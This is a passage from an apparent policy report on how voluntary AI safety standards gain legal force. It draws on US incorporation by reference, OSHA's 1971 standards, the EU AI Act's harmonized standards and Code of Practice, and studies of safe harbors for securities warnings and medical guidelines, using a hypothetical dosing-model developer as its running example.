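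| How does a new edition gain legal effect? | The agency amends its regulation | The European Commission, the EU's executive, cites the new edition |

### Incorporation by reference in the United States

Federal agencies normally have to print their rules in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. But by statute, an outside document counts as published there if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves the citation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018).

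An agency that wanted to make the dosing test binding would first propose a regulation that cites a particular edition of it. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) also requires the agency to summarize the standard and explain how the people affected can get it. The agency would then consider public comments, file a copy of the standard with the Office and ask the Director for approval. Once the regulation took effect, a developer that skipped part of the test would break federal law, as if the agency had written the test itself.

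The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-119* (2016) gives agencies detailed instructions for applying the act. Neither document puts any duty on Larkfield, because a private standard binds no one until an agency cites it. But because of them, a standard written for voluntary use has a fair chance of becoming law later.

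A standard incorporated this way is a mandate, so Larkfield could pass the compulsory test and still lose to the kidney patient.

### The workplace safety rules of 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created a much faster way to write technical standards into law. For two years from April 28, 1971, section 6(a) let the Secretary of Labor turn any "national consensus standard" into a binding rule without public notice and comment, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. The Secretary was supposed to adopt every such standard unless it would not make workers safer. Many of the standards came from two private bodies, the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association.

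J. J. Keller's *Purpose and scope* reproduces the official reasons for the shortcut. Congress wanted rules quickly, industry already knew these standards, and the people affected had already had a chance to give their views. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because an employer commenting on voluntary guidance knows it can ignore a bad clause and might have objected much harder to the same clause as law.

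In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, copied many "should" clauses into its rules and then struggled to enforce them. Changing the wording also failed in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977), where a federal appeals court refused to enforce a scaffold rule because the government had changed "should" to "shall" without ordinary rulemaking.

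OSHA eventually revoked most of these clauses. Its *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) removed 153 of the 194 provisions the agency had proposed to revoke, and specified that when a rule cites an outside standard, only the standard's mandatory clauses bind employers. The agency acknowledged that some of the provisions it reviewed gave employers valuable guidance about significant hazards.

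Much AI guidance is advisory. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which some state safe harbors now cite, largely describes outcomes and leaves organizations to decide how to reach them. If a statute protects developers that "comply" with such guidance, a court will have to decide whether a developer that rejected half of the suggestions complied. Legislators could avoid that dispute by listing the clauses a developer must follow to be protected.

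### Outdated text

OSHA's power to adopt existing standards without ordinary rulemaking expired in 1973, so it has had to use that process to replace the ones it adopted. In 1978 it revoked about 900 provisions that it considered unnecessary. Its limits on workers' exposure to chemicals have been harder to change. Most date from 1971 and are based on a list that a private association of industrial hygienists published in 1968. OSHA tried to modernize them in 1989 with a single rule covering 428 substances, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately.

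According to the Office of the Federal Register, each approval to incorporate a standard covers a specific version, so agencies can't automatically adopt later editions. This keeps private committees from changing federal law by revising a standard, but it also leaves the old version in force until the agency acts. OSHA reduces the problem by not fining employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well as the incorporated one.

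The same delay would be far more damaging for AI. A dosing test that is demanding for 2026 models could be trivial for 2028 models, and Larkfield would still have to pay to run it. An optional standard can become just as outdated, but Larkfield could then switch to a better test and lose only the legal benefit. It might not switch if that benefit was large.

### Paying to read the law

Private standards bodies fund much of their work by selling copies of their standards, so a firm may have to pay to read a rule that binds it. Petitioners asked the Office of the Federal Register to define "reasonably available" and wanted free online access. In its 2014 rule, the Office left the phrase undefined and required agencies to explain what access they had arranged.

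Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, bought a private organization's model building code and posted it there as the law of two small towns that had adopted it. The organization claimed copyright infringement, but in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the code, as the law of those towns, was in the public domain. The court distinguished model codes, which are written for governments to enact, from standards that a law merely cites.

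*ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) concerned standards of the second kind. A nonprofit had posted hundreds of private standards online, and three standards bodies sued. A different appeals court held that posting the standards agencies had incorporated into law was fair use, because the nonprofit made no money from it and was informing people about the law. The court did not decide whether incorporation ends the copyright.

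Standards bodies make a serious argument that if they can't sell their standards, someone else will have to pay for drafting them. The obvious sponsors would be companies with a stake in the text, and they might expect influence in return. But the court in the ASTM case found little evidence that free copies had hurt sales. For AI, whether this problem arises will depend on which document a legislature picks, since NIST's framework is free and ISO/IEC 42001 is for sale.

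### The EU method, step by step

Until 1985, EU product laws often contained long technical specifications, which legislators were slow to agree on and slow to update. Under the "New Approach" of that year, legislation sets only the essential requirements and leaves the details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

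1. Legislators write a general requirement. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
2. The Commission asks one or more of three private European bodies, called CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard that fills in the details.
3. A committee of experts drafts it, and outsiders can comment during a public consultation.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the legislation. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, and the text becomes a "harmonized standard" with legal effect.
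5. Regulators then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the requirements the standard covers.

Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system that hasn't applied harmonized standards must describe in detail, in its technical file, how it met each requirement. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, a provider can assess the system itself only if it applies the harmonized standards in full. Otherwise, it must pay an outside assessor, known as a notified body.

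Suppose Larkfield's own test would cost €1 million a year less than the standard one. Larkfield would still use the standard test if it expected its own to add more than €1 million a year in paperwork, delays and arguments with regulators. For a small developer with no regulatory lawyers, these extra costs could quickly exceed the savings.

However, the presumption protects a firm much less against an injured customer than against a regulator. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had bought crushed rock for a youth center in Dublin, and pyrite in the rock made the building crack. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonized standard is part of EU law, so it could interpret the standard for this kind of rock. But it held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was of acceptable quality under sales law. A European firm can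 therefore meet a harmonized standard and satisfy regulators but still lose a lawsuit over the product.

The French breast implant scandal shows that a product can be unsafe even when its manufacturer has a well-documented, approved quality system. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system. TÜV visited eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. This was a case of fraud, and we can't infer from one scandal how often certified products are unsafe.

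### The AI Act's missing standards

Article 40 of the AI Act applies the presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose models. High-risk uses include hiring and law enforcement. In Europe, Larkfield's model would probably count as high-risk too, because software that guides treatment is generally a medical device.

The standards are badly late. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2025, they announced emergency measures in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in consultation could skip the usual final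 vote.

EU legislators then postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators didn't legally have to wait for the standards, since firms can meet the requirements in other ways. Their decision is good evidence that governments and firms treat harmonized standards as nearly indispensable, even though they are legally voluntary.

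By late October 2026 only one AI standard, EN 18286, had the presumption of conformity. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the procedures and records they use to control their work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to July 12 and its legal effect to October 14. Its effect is modest for now, because it covers one article and the duty it supports doesn't apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything."

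Larkfield could not use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The Commission concluded that the ISO standard was unsuitable for Article 17 because it uses a different concept of "risk" from the AI Act and has a different overall aim. A company that adopted the best-known international standard early, expecting it to count in Europe, would have to redo some of the work.

### Who writes the standards, and who can see them

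The committee drafting the AI standards, JTC 21, does not publish its members' affiliations. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate it. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire circulated within the committee, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, but it admitted it had no official figures. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to declare whom they represent.

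Commission officials attend the meetings as observers. They can tell the drafters what the law requires and can refuse to cite a finished standard, but they don't write it or vote on it. In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Parliament or a member state can also object formally after a standard is cited. These checks are useful against a standard that falls short of the law. They are weaker where the law is vague, because requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy leaves most of the decision to the committee.

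The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, without finding maladministration. However, the title of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates that she wants the process to be more open.

The public has a stronger claim to read a finished standard than its drafts. In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two nonprofits the harmonized standards they had requested on toy safety and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Court reasoned that standards that form part of EU law should be open to the people they affect. The Commission reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the *Official Journal* and that drafts and minutes can therefore stay confidential.

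On that reading, EN 18286 has been open to disclosure requests since October, but iTeh Standards still sells it as a PDF (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). A small developer that wants to know what the standard requires can either buy it or file a request and wait.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Commission has not yet requested harmonized standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Instead, it points developers to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

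About two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Developers that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists, but only a harmonized standard can confer a presumption of conformity. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Other developers must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

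Most of the leading Western developers therefore accepted an optional code for a fairly weak legal reward. They may also have wanted to please customers and regulators, or may already have been following much of the Code. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the Code is not quite mandatory in practice, at least for a company that has the resources to defend its own approach.

It is too early to know whether the Code makes models safer. The Commission gained its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. EU and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act the same day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Some of the Code's commitments are still unclear. Under Commitment 8, for example, developers decide who within the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk.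 A company could easily satisfy this with an organization chart and change nothing else. More than a year after the first companies signed the Code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) still treated the commitment's interpretation as an open question.

The AI Act also lets the Commission give the Code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. In February 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission how it was deciding whether to do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). Meta would presumably find a code with that status harder to refuse.

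### The new Product Liability Directive

None of this directly compensates anyone. Europeans will rely partly on the new Product Liability Directive for compensation, which applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. Liability under the directive is strict, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

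Article 10 eases that burden by making the court presume a defect in three situations:

- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- The manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use.

The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but it then has to prove that the product was *not* defective.

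Suppose Larkfield sells a new model to an Irish hospital in 2029, and a patient there suffers the same tenfold overdose. If she proves that Larkfield skipped testing that the AI Act requires, the court will presume that the model was defective. Proving only that Larkfield ignored a harmonized standard won't create that presumption, because the standard was never mandatory. But Larkfield would then have to persuade the court that its own testing met the legal requirement, which would be much harder than showing that it had followed the standard.

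The directive reverses the usual safe harbor. It raises the liability risk for firms that break the rules but does not guarantee protection for those that follow them. The incentive to comply can be as strong as under a safe harbor. On the earlier figures for Larkfield, if a proven breach added 30 percentage points to its chance of liability, avoiding one would be worth $3 million a year.

Following every standard would not give Larkfield a complete defense if the model still got the dose wrong. The directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a voluntary standard probably wouldn't qualify, and no standard is likely to require a tenfold overdose. Larkfield would therefore still have an incentive to take precautions that the standard leaves out, an incentive that a strong safe harbor would have weakened.

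The rule on evidence also weakens a developer's legal reason to avoid documenting risks. If a court orders a developer to produce its test records and it can't or won't, the court may presume a defect that those records might have disproved.

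## Statistical studies of safe harbors in other fields

The histories of copyright and technical standards show what firms did after a law changed, but seldom how much of it the law caused. Estimating that requires a comparison, ideally between firms with a lot to gain from legal protection and similar firms with little to gain. Researchers have measured how publicly traded American companies and some American doctors responded to rules much like an AI safe harbor. Nobody assigned the protection at random, so the groups they compared may have differed in other ways too.

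### Companies' risk warnings

If a company predicts that its sales will grow by 20% and they fall instead, its shareholders may sue for fraud. Congress worried that such suits were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore shields a company from liability for forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts, that come with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. A company with one big customer might warn that the customer could leave. Most public companies could choose whether to put such warnings in their annual reports until 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, made them compulsory.

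The bargain resembles a safe harbor for model cards. A company gets protection for disclosing its weaknesses, but it has reasons not to disclose them, because competitors and investors will read them too. Courts have also let companies refer back to the warnings in their annual reports when they make forecasts in press releases or on investor calls, much as a single model card might protect Larkfield's model in thousands of consultations.

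Courts have interpreted "meaningful" fairly strictly. They have refused protection when warnings were cursory, when the wording stayed the same while the risks changed, or when an average investor could not have understood them. But a company does not have to name the particular risk that later causes the loss.

Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, asked whether companies that faced more lawsuits wrote better warnings. They estimated each company's yearly chance of a securities class action from its size, share price, trading volume and industry. That chance averaged 13.1% in the riskiest tenth of companies and only 0.6% in the tenth just below the median. If lawsuits cost every company the same, protection worth $1 million a year to a company in the riskiest tenth would be worth about $46,000 to one just below the median.

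They then picked 181 companies at random from those that had been in the riskiest 10% at least once between 1996 and 2004, and 112 from those that had never been in the riskiest 40%. Because companies put their warnings in different places before 2005, the researchers had to find the text in each annual report by hand. They followed both groups through 2010.

The median high-risk company wrote 265 words of warnings in 1996, the first year after the act passed, and 6,602 by 2010. The median low-risk company wrote no more than 600 words in any year before the SEC's rule.

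Annual reports were getting longer anyway, so Nelson and Pritchard also compared the length of the warnings with that of management's discussion of the company's results in the same report. At high-risk companies, the warnings grew quickly until 2000 and then leveled off at about half the length of the discussion. At low-risk companies, they stayed at about a tenth of its length until 2005.

The adoption rule predicts this pattern. The same protection was available to every company, but while those at risk of lawsuits adopted it, the others mostly did not. Even the companies at risk took about five years, so the first year of an AI safe harbor is probably too early to judge it.

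The gap between companies facing more and fewer lawsuits remained after Nelson and Pritchard adjusted for size, growth, the number of business lines and the wordiness of the rest of the report. These adjustments matter because companies facing more lawsuits tend to be larger and to grow faster, so they may simply have more risks to describe. Companies in the high-risk group also wrote more when their own chance of a lawsuit rose, which fixed differences between companies cannot explain, but this result was only borderline significant. Companies did not cut their warnings when the chance of a lawsuit fell, presumably because leaving old text in has almost no downside.

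A harder problem is that the data start in 1996, after the act had passed. A company that fears lawsuits might warn its investors even without a statute, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the safe harbor from the effect of the lawsuits. Earlier research that Nelson and Pritchard cite suggests that the statute did make a difference. After 1995, companies that announced disappointing earnings in advance were less likely to be sued, and courts dismissed more of the suits that alleged fraud in forecasts, so *q*₁ was lower than *q*₀ in the adoption formula.

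### Copied text and useful text

A company can also fill pages with warnings that tell investors nothing. That would be paper compliance, and Nelson and Pritchard had a way to look for it. They broke each year's warnings into overlapping three-word sequences and compared them with the previous year's:

*R* = (sequences that appear in both texts) ÷ (sequences that appear in either text).

If a company changes "we depend on one supplier" to "we depend on two suppliers," the two versions share one of their five distinct sequences, so *R* is 0.2, compared with 1 for identical texts.

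The median score was about 0.61 at high-risk companies and 0.77 at low-risk ones. Warnings from two different companies typically scored about 0.01. Some repetition is reasonable, because a company's risks do not all change every year. But in every year, both groups reused more of their warnings than of their management discussion, and the warnings were harder to read. Even though courts had said boilerplate earns no protection, companies at high risk of lawsuits recycled most of their text, though less of it than low-risk companies did.

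The researchers also tested whether the warnings were informative by checking whether companies with unusually long warnings had more volatile share prices over the following year, after allowing for their current volatility. Before 2005, this was true of high-risk companies. At low-risk companies, longer warnings went with slightly lower volatility, so an investor who read them as a sign of danger would have been wrong.

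After the SEC made warnings compulsory, much of the difference between the two groups disappeared. Low-risk companies wrote far longer and more readable warnings. Longer warnings were now associated with higher volatility in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Low-risk companies' warnings were still typically less than half as long as the other group's. These companies wrote a lot of new text in 2005 but soon went back to copying as much as before.

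These findings are more favorable to safe harbors than the usual complaint about boilerplate suggests. Companies gave investors informative warnings when the threat of lawsuits was real and a judge might examine whether the warnings were meaningful. A statute that protects any developer with a published model card would not provide for that examination. But the safe harbor gave little incentive to companies that did not expect lawsuits, and they wrote useful warnings only when required to. A state that wants a model card from every developer, including those that don't expect to be sued, would probably have to require one.

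More informative warnings may help investors price a share, but the study did not measure whether companies committed less fraud or took fewer foolish risks.

The compulsory warnings may also have changed what managers were willing to say. HKUST (2022), a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a comparison between companies that had published warnings voluntarily and "late disclosers" that started only when the SEC required it. The late disclosers then issued more forward-looking statements, apparently because their managers felt safer from lawsuits. The early group had chosen to disclose, so the two groups' disclosure trends may have differed for other reasons.

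Congress wanted more forecasts, so this counts as a success for securities law. The same response could be less welcome in AI. Suppose Larkfield has kept its model out of children's hospitals because a mistake there would be so expensive. Once a card gives it legal protection, Larkfield may decide to sell there. The chance of harm, *p*, would then go up even if the card made the model somewhat safer for each patient.

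### Maine's guidelines for doctors

Maine came closer than the securities law to testing the kind of defense that AI bills propose. In the 1980s, malpractice claims and insurance premiums rose sharply across the country. Claims against doctors insured by the nation's largest malpractice insurer rose from 2.6 per 100 doctors in 1974 to 13.9 in 1991, according to *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Many doctors responded by ordering tests mainly to protect themselves in court, a habit known as defensive medicine.

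In 1990 Maine's legislature gave doctors in a few specialties an affirmative defense against malpractice claims. A participating doctor could cite having followed an official guideline, without needing an expert witness to say what good care was. The guidelines took effect on January 1, 1992, in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, radiology, and obstetrics and gynecology. GAO counts 20 guidelines, while *Maine's Medical Liability Demonstration Project* (Smith 2011) counts 19.

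The legislature hoped doctors would take fewer precautions. For example, when a car crash victim arrived at the emergency room strapped to a board, most doctors would X-ray the neck before removing the collar, for fear of a lawsuit. But a fracture is extremely unlikely if the patient is conscious, has no neck pain and shows no sign of nerve damage, so the guideline specified when an X-ray was necessary. Following such a rule can mean missing an injury, so doctors without legal protection have good reason to order the extra X-rays. GAO cites a study of 1,500 skull X-rays in which limiting them to patients with certain symptoms would have avoided 435 X-rays and missed one fracture.

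In principle, joining left a doctor who broke a guideline no worse off, because the patient could not mention the guideline in court unless the doctor did so first. The defense would take effect in a specialty only if at least half of its doctors joined. Participation ranged from 87% of radiologists to 92% of emergency physicians.

The doctors joined even though a leading malpractice insurer had sent its doctors a letter with discouraging opinions from defense lawyers. One lawyer predicted "check-list litigation," in which the outcome for a doctor would depend on a missed item. The insurer worried that courts would eventually let patients use the guidelines too. Some of the doctors who stayed out said they were following legal advice. Others disliked what they called cookbook medicine or had missed the deadline.

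The high turnout is weaker evidence than it seems that legal protection attracted doctors, because the guidelines were easy to adopt. In a survey, the most common reason for joining, at 15%, was that the guidelines were reasonable, were good medicine or would not change the doctor's practice. Another 13% hoped to reduce the risk of lawsuits, and 12% thought it was time to try something. Doctors held two-thirds of the seats on the committees that chose the guidelines, and the committees avoided anything that would require equipment found only in large hospitals. Participants told GAO that the guidelines mostly wrote into law what they already did, or gave them legal protection for dropping unnecessary tests.

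And then nobody used the defense. In eight years, no doctor raised it in a Maine court, and the legislature let the project lapse. Smith, who was involved in the project and still defends the idea, offers several explanations:

- The guidelines covered very little. He estimates, without much evidence, that they touched 1% to 2% of malpractice cases.
- The choice of defense belonged to the doctor's lawyer and insurer, who had doubted the project from the start and did not want to be the first to test the statute in the state's highest court.
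- Defense lawyers preferred to show jurors a thoughtful doctor using judgment. They feared that a doctor who pointed to a protocol would look like someone working from a recipe.
- It was hard to write a guideline broad enough for a whole specialty to accept and narrow enough to settle a particular case.

The defense could have had some effect even though it went unused. Maine sends malpractice claims to a screening panel before trial, and lawyers told GAO that the guidelines would matter most there. A unanimous panel finding against the patient can be used at trial, so some patients might have dropped their claims after learning that the doctor had followed a guideline. Court records would not show this. But as of September 1993, GAO had found no malpractice case that the guidelines had affected.

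It is also unknown whether Maine's doctors ordered fewer tests. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) reported that there was too little data to tell. The main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible computer systems, and doctors recorded their diagnoses and procedures inconsistently. The remaining evidence is GAO's interviews with eight participating doctors, whose names the state licensing board had supplied. Two anesthesiologists said the guidelines had given them the confidence to skip needless tests before surgery, and another doctor said they had led his hospital to buy equipment it needed to comply. These accounts are plausible, but doctors who liked the project enough to join it were likely to speak well of it.

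Maine called this a demonstration project but did not arrange to collect the data needed to show its effects. A state that passes an AI safe harbor could avoid this problem with little effort by deciding in advance what developers must record and having them record it for a year before the protection begins.

### Malpractice claims in Oregon

Maine had few guidelines, so perhaps a broader set would have done more. To test this, Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, examined how a safe harbor for doctors who followed guidelines would have changed Oregon malpractice claims that closed between 2002 and 2009.

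A safe harbor for doctors would have changed the outcome of hardly any malpractice claims. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports that the outcome would have shifted in the doctor's favor in 1% of cases. Healthcare Dive puts the number at 3 claims out of 970, or about 0.3%. The two summaries do not match, but the effect is very small in both.

For Larkfield, a protection that changed 1% of outcomes would be worth $100,000 a year, compared with $3 million for the card. No developer would adopt a costly standard for that reward, even if the statute called the protection an "affirmative defense."

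The main reason is that guidelines and lawsuits tend to be about different things. For example, a guideline on when to operate does not help a surgeon who is sued for cutting an artery. A safe harbor protects a defendant only where the standard covers the conduct in dispute, and the Oregon study suggests that this overlap can be very small even in a field with an enormous number of standards.

The study found that following the guidelines could have helped patients more often than the safe harbor would have helped doctors. KevinMD (2014), a medical commentary site, reports that doctors could have avoided 41 of the injuries by following the guidelines. That is about 4% of the claims, several times the share in which the safe harbor would have protected a doctor. The true benefit could be larger, because most malpractice injuries never lead to a claim. GAO cites studies in California and New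 York that found only about one in eight to ten malpractice errors led to a claim.

But those 41 patients would have benefited only if the safe harbor had persuaded their doctors to follow the guidelines. The study did not test that, because it reviewed old cases and assumed that everyone's behavior would have stayed the same. It found that the protection would almost never have mattered in court, which gives doctors little reason to change their practice. They might still do so if they believed the protection was stronger than it was, or if the law drew their attention to guidelines they had overlooked. KevinMD also reports that 14 claims would have gone against doctors, so a lawyer who read the study closely might advise a client to be wary of the safe harbor.

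*Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, found no safe harbor laws in force for doctors who follow guidelines that researchers could study. It also cited survey evidence that doctors did not trust guidelines to protect them.

### A new standard for every doctor

Doctors do seem to respond when the law changes what counts as good care for all of them. Many states used to judge doctors by local customs but gradually switched to national standards.

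Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, used yearly data on surgery in each US county and found that local surgery rates moved toward the national rate after a state adopted the national standard. The shift was larger in rural counties, perhaps because some of them had customs further from the national norm.

Other changes to malpractice law appear to affect medical practice less. Frakes and Jena find that liability has had a limited independent effect on practice, and they suspect that researchers have been studying the wrong reforms. Most studies examine measures such as caps on damages, which make a lost lawsuit cheaper. But the law already judges most doctors by what their profession customarily does, so a doctor who follows custom is fairly safe from liability with or without a cap. Changing the clinical standard changes what a doctor has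 to do to be safe.

In the adoption formula, a cap lowers *L*, while a new standard changes which conduct leads to a low *q*. If the same holds for AI developers, legislators should pay more attention to what a safe harbor's standard requires than to how generous its protection is. A modest presumption tied to a demanding dosing test could change Larkfield's behavior more than full immunity for completing a short form.

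The county data have limits as evidence about safe harbors. Doctors could not opt out of the national standard. States also chose when to switch, and some may have switched because their doctors were already moving toward national practice. And a county's care does not necessarily improve when its surgery rate moves toward the national rate. If doctors nationwide operate too often and the county's doctors did not, its care gets worse.

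Lawyers still disagree about how much weight guidelines deserve. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of US law often influence judges, recently approved its first summary of medical malpractice law. Hall (2025), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, explains that the summary lets an authoritative guideline serve as *prima facie* evidence that a doctor met the standard of care, which is evidence that suffices unless the other side rebuts it. Two of the project's advisers, both prominent lawyers for patients, object that patients do not get the same use of guidelines when a doctor ignores one. Trial lawyers in Maine had opposed the 1990 law for a similar reason.

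Hall replies that professional standards carry more weight in malpractice cases than industry standards do in ordinary negligence cases, although *Helling v. Carey*, the glaucoma case, was an exception. A doctor who follows the profession's practice therefore already has much of the protection that a guideline safe harbor would offer, which may partly explain why such a law changes so little. An AI developer gets far less protection from following industry practice, as the tugboat case shows. A safe harbor would add more protection for the developer than for the doctor, so the Oregon figure of 1% or less probably understates what a well-designed AI statute could do.

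### Which results apply to AI

| Field | Protection | Adoption | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company risk warnings, 1996–2004 | No liability for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings | High among companies likely to face lawsuits, low among the rest | Warnings from high-risk companies helped investors judge risk; effect on fraud not measured |
| The same warnings from 2005 | The same, but the SEC also required the warnings | Rose sharply among low-risk companies | Low-risk companies' warnings became more informative; effect on fraud not measured |
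| Maine doctors, 1992 to about 2000 | Affirmative defense for following a guideline | 87% to 92% of eligible doctors joined, often with little change in practice | Unknown; no doctor used the defense in court |
| Oregon claims, 2002–2009 | A hypothetical safe harbor for following guidelines | Not tested | Following the guidelines could have prevented 41 injuries |
| Surgery after states adopted national standards of care | None; the legal standard changed for every doctor | Local surgery rates moved toward the national rate | Convergence alone does not show whether patients did better |

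The securities result should carry over best because it depends on a simple motive that AI companies share. Developers that expect lawsuits, such as the companies now defending suits over chatbots and escaped agents, will adopt the standard. Others will need another reason to adopt it. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model for a niche market may not expect to be sued, whether or not its product is safe.

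An AI safe harbor is unlikely to match Maine's participation rate. Maine's doctors could join at almost no cost and with little legal risk, and their own colleagues had chosen the guidelines. Most AI standards would cost a developer real money. If 90% of developers did join in an AI law's first year, the most likely explanation would be that the standard required very little.

Safety standards probably overlap even less with the subjects of lawsuits in AI than in medicine. By 1993, American doctors had more than 1,300 practice guidelines, many from long-established specialty societies, yet Maine's committees settled on about 20 that applied to few lawsuits. AI developers have only a few new, general frameworks. Larkfield's card could describe its training data in detail and contain nothing about overdoses in kidney patients.

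Legislators could check for this before they pass a law. Kachalia and colleagues needed hundreds of closed claims, which do not exist for AI, but legislative staff could read the complaints filed so far and ask whether the proposed standard addresses the conduct in each one. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, depends largely on whether the company kept its own promises about secure testing. A safe harbor for publishing a model card would do little for the defendant in that case or for the people the case is meant to protect.

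Maine's obstetrics committee updated its guidelines in March 1993, a little over a year after they took effect, to match changes in the national standards. AI tests go out of date faster, so a committee would have to revise them more often.

The hardest thing to borrow from these fields is their ability to measure results. Nelson and Pritchard estimated the risk of lawsuits from more than 58,000 yearly observations of companies. Suppose that 20 AI developers each have Larkfield's 2% yearly risk of causing a serious harm. They would cause about four such harms in a decade. If a safe harbor led all of them to adopt the useful card, which cuts the risk to 1.2%, they would cause two or three. Researchers could not distinguish that large improvement from luck. They would have to count smaller and more frequent failures, such as wrong doses that a pharmacist catches in time, and hope that the precautions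 that prevent those also prevent serious harms.

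## AI safe harbors enacted by US states

The AI safe harbors that Colorado, Texas and Utah have enacted since 2024 help companies only against state enforcement. They are narrower than Maine's safe harbor for doctors, which was a defense against lawsuits from patients. If Larkfield sold its prescription model in any of those three states, the kidney patient could still sue, and the safe harbor would give Larkfield no defense.

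Fryc surveyed laws in Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana that refer to voluntary standards, and concluded that frameworks like NIST's are becoming legal requirements in practice. The statutes give that conclusion little support, because Colorado has since repealed its provisions, and California, New York and Montana offer no protection from liability in return for following a standard.

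| Law | Standard | Legal effect | Claims it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed before it took effect) | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | Affirmative defense, if the company also found and fixed its violation | The attorney general's, under the act |
| Texas, in force since January 2026 | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework | No liability for violations the company finds through internal review | The attorney general's, under the act |
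| Utah, in force since May 2025 | A safety policy that the company writes and files | Affirmative defense | Professional licensing cases |
| Montana, 2025 | NIST's framework, an ISO standard or another recognized framework | Mandate to consider one of them, with no stated penalty | None |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Whichever standards the developer chooses | Mandate to disclose its approach | None |
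| New York, from January 2027 | Whichever standards the developer chooses | Mandate to disclose its approach | None |

### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants, and the employers using it, would all have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination by the software.

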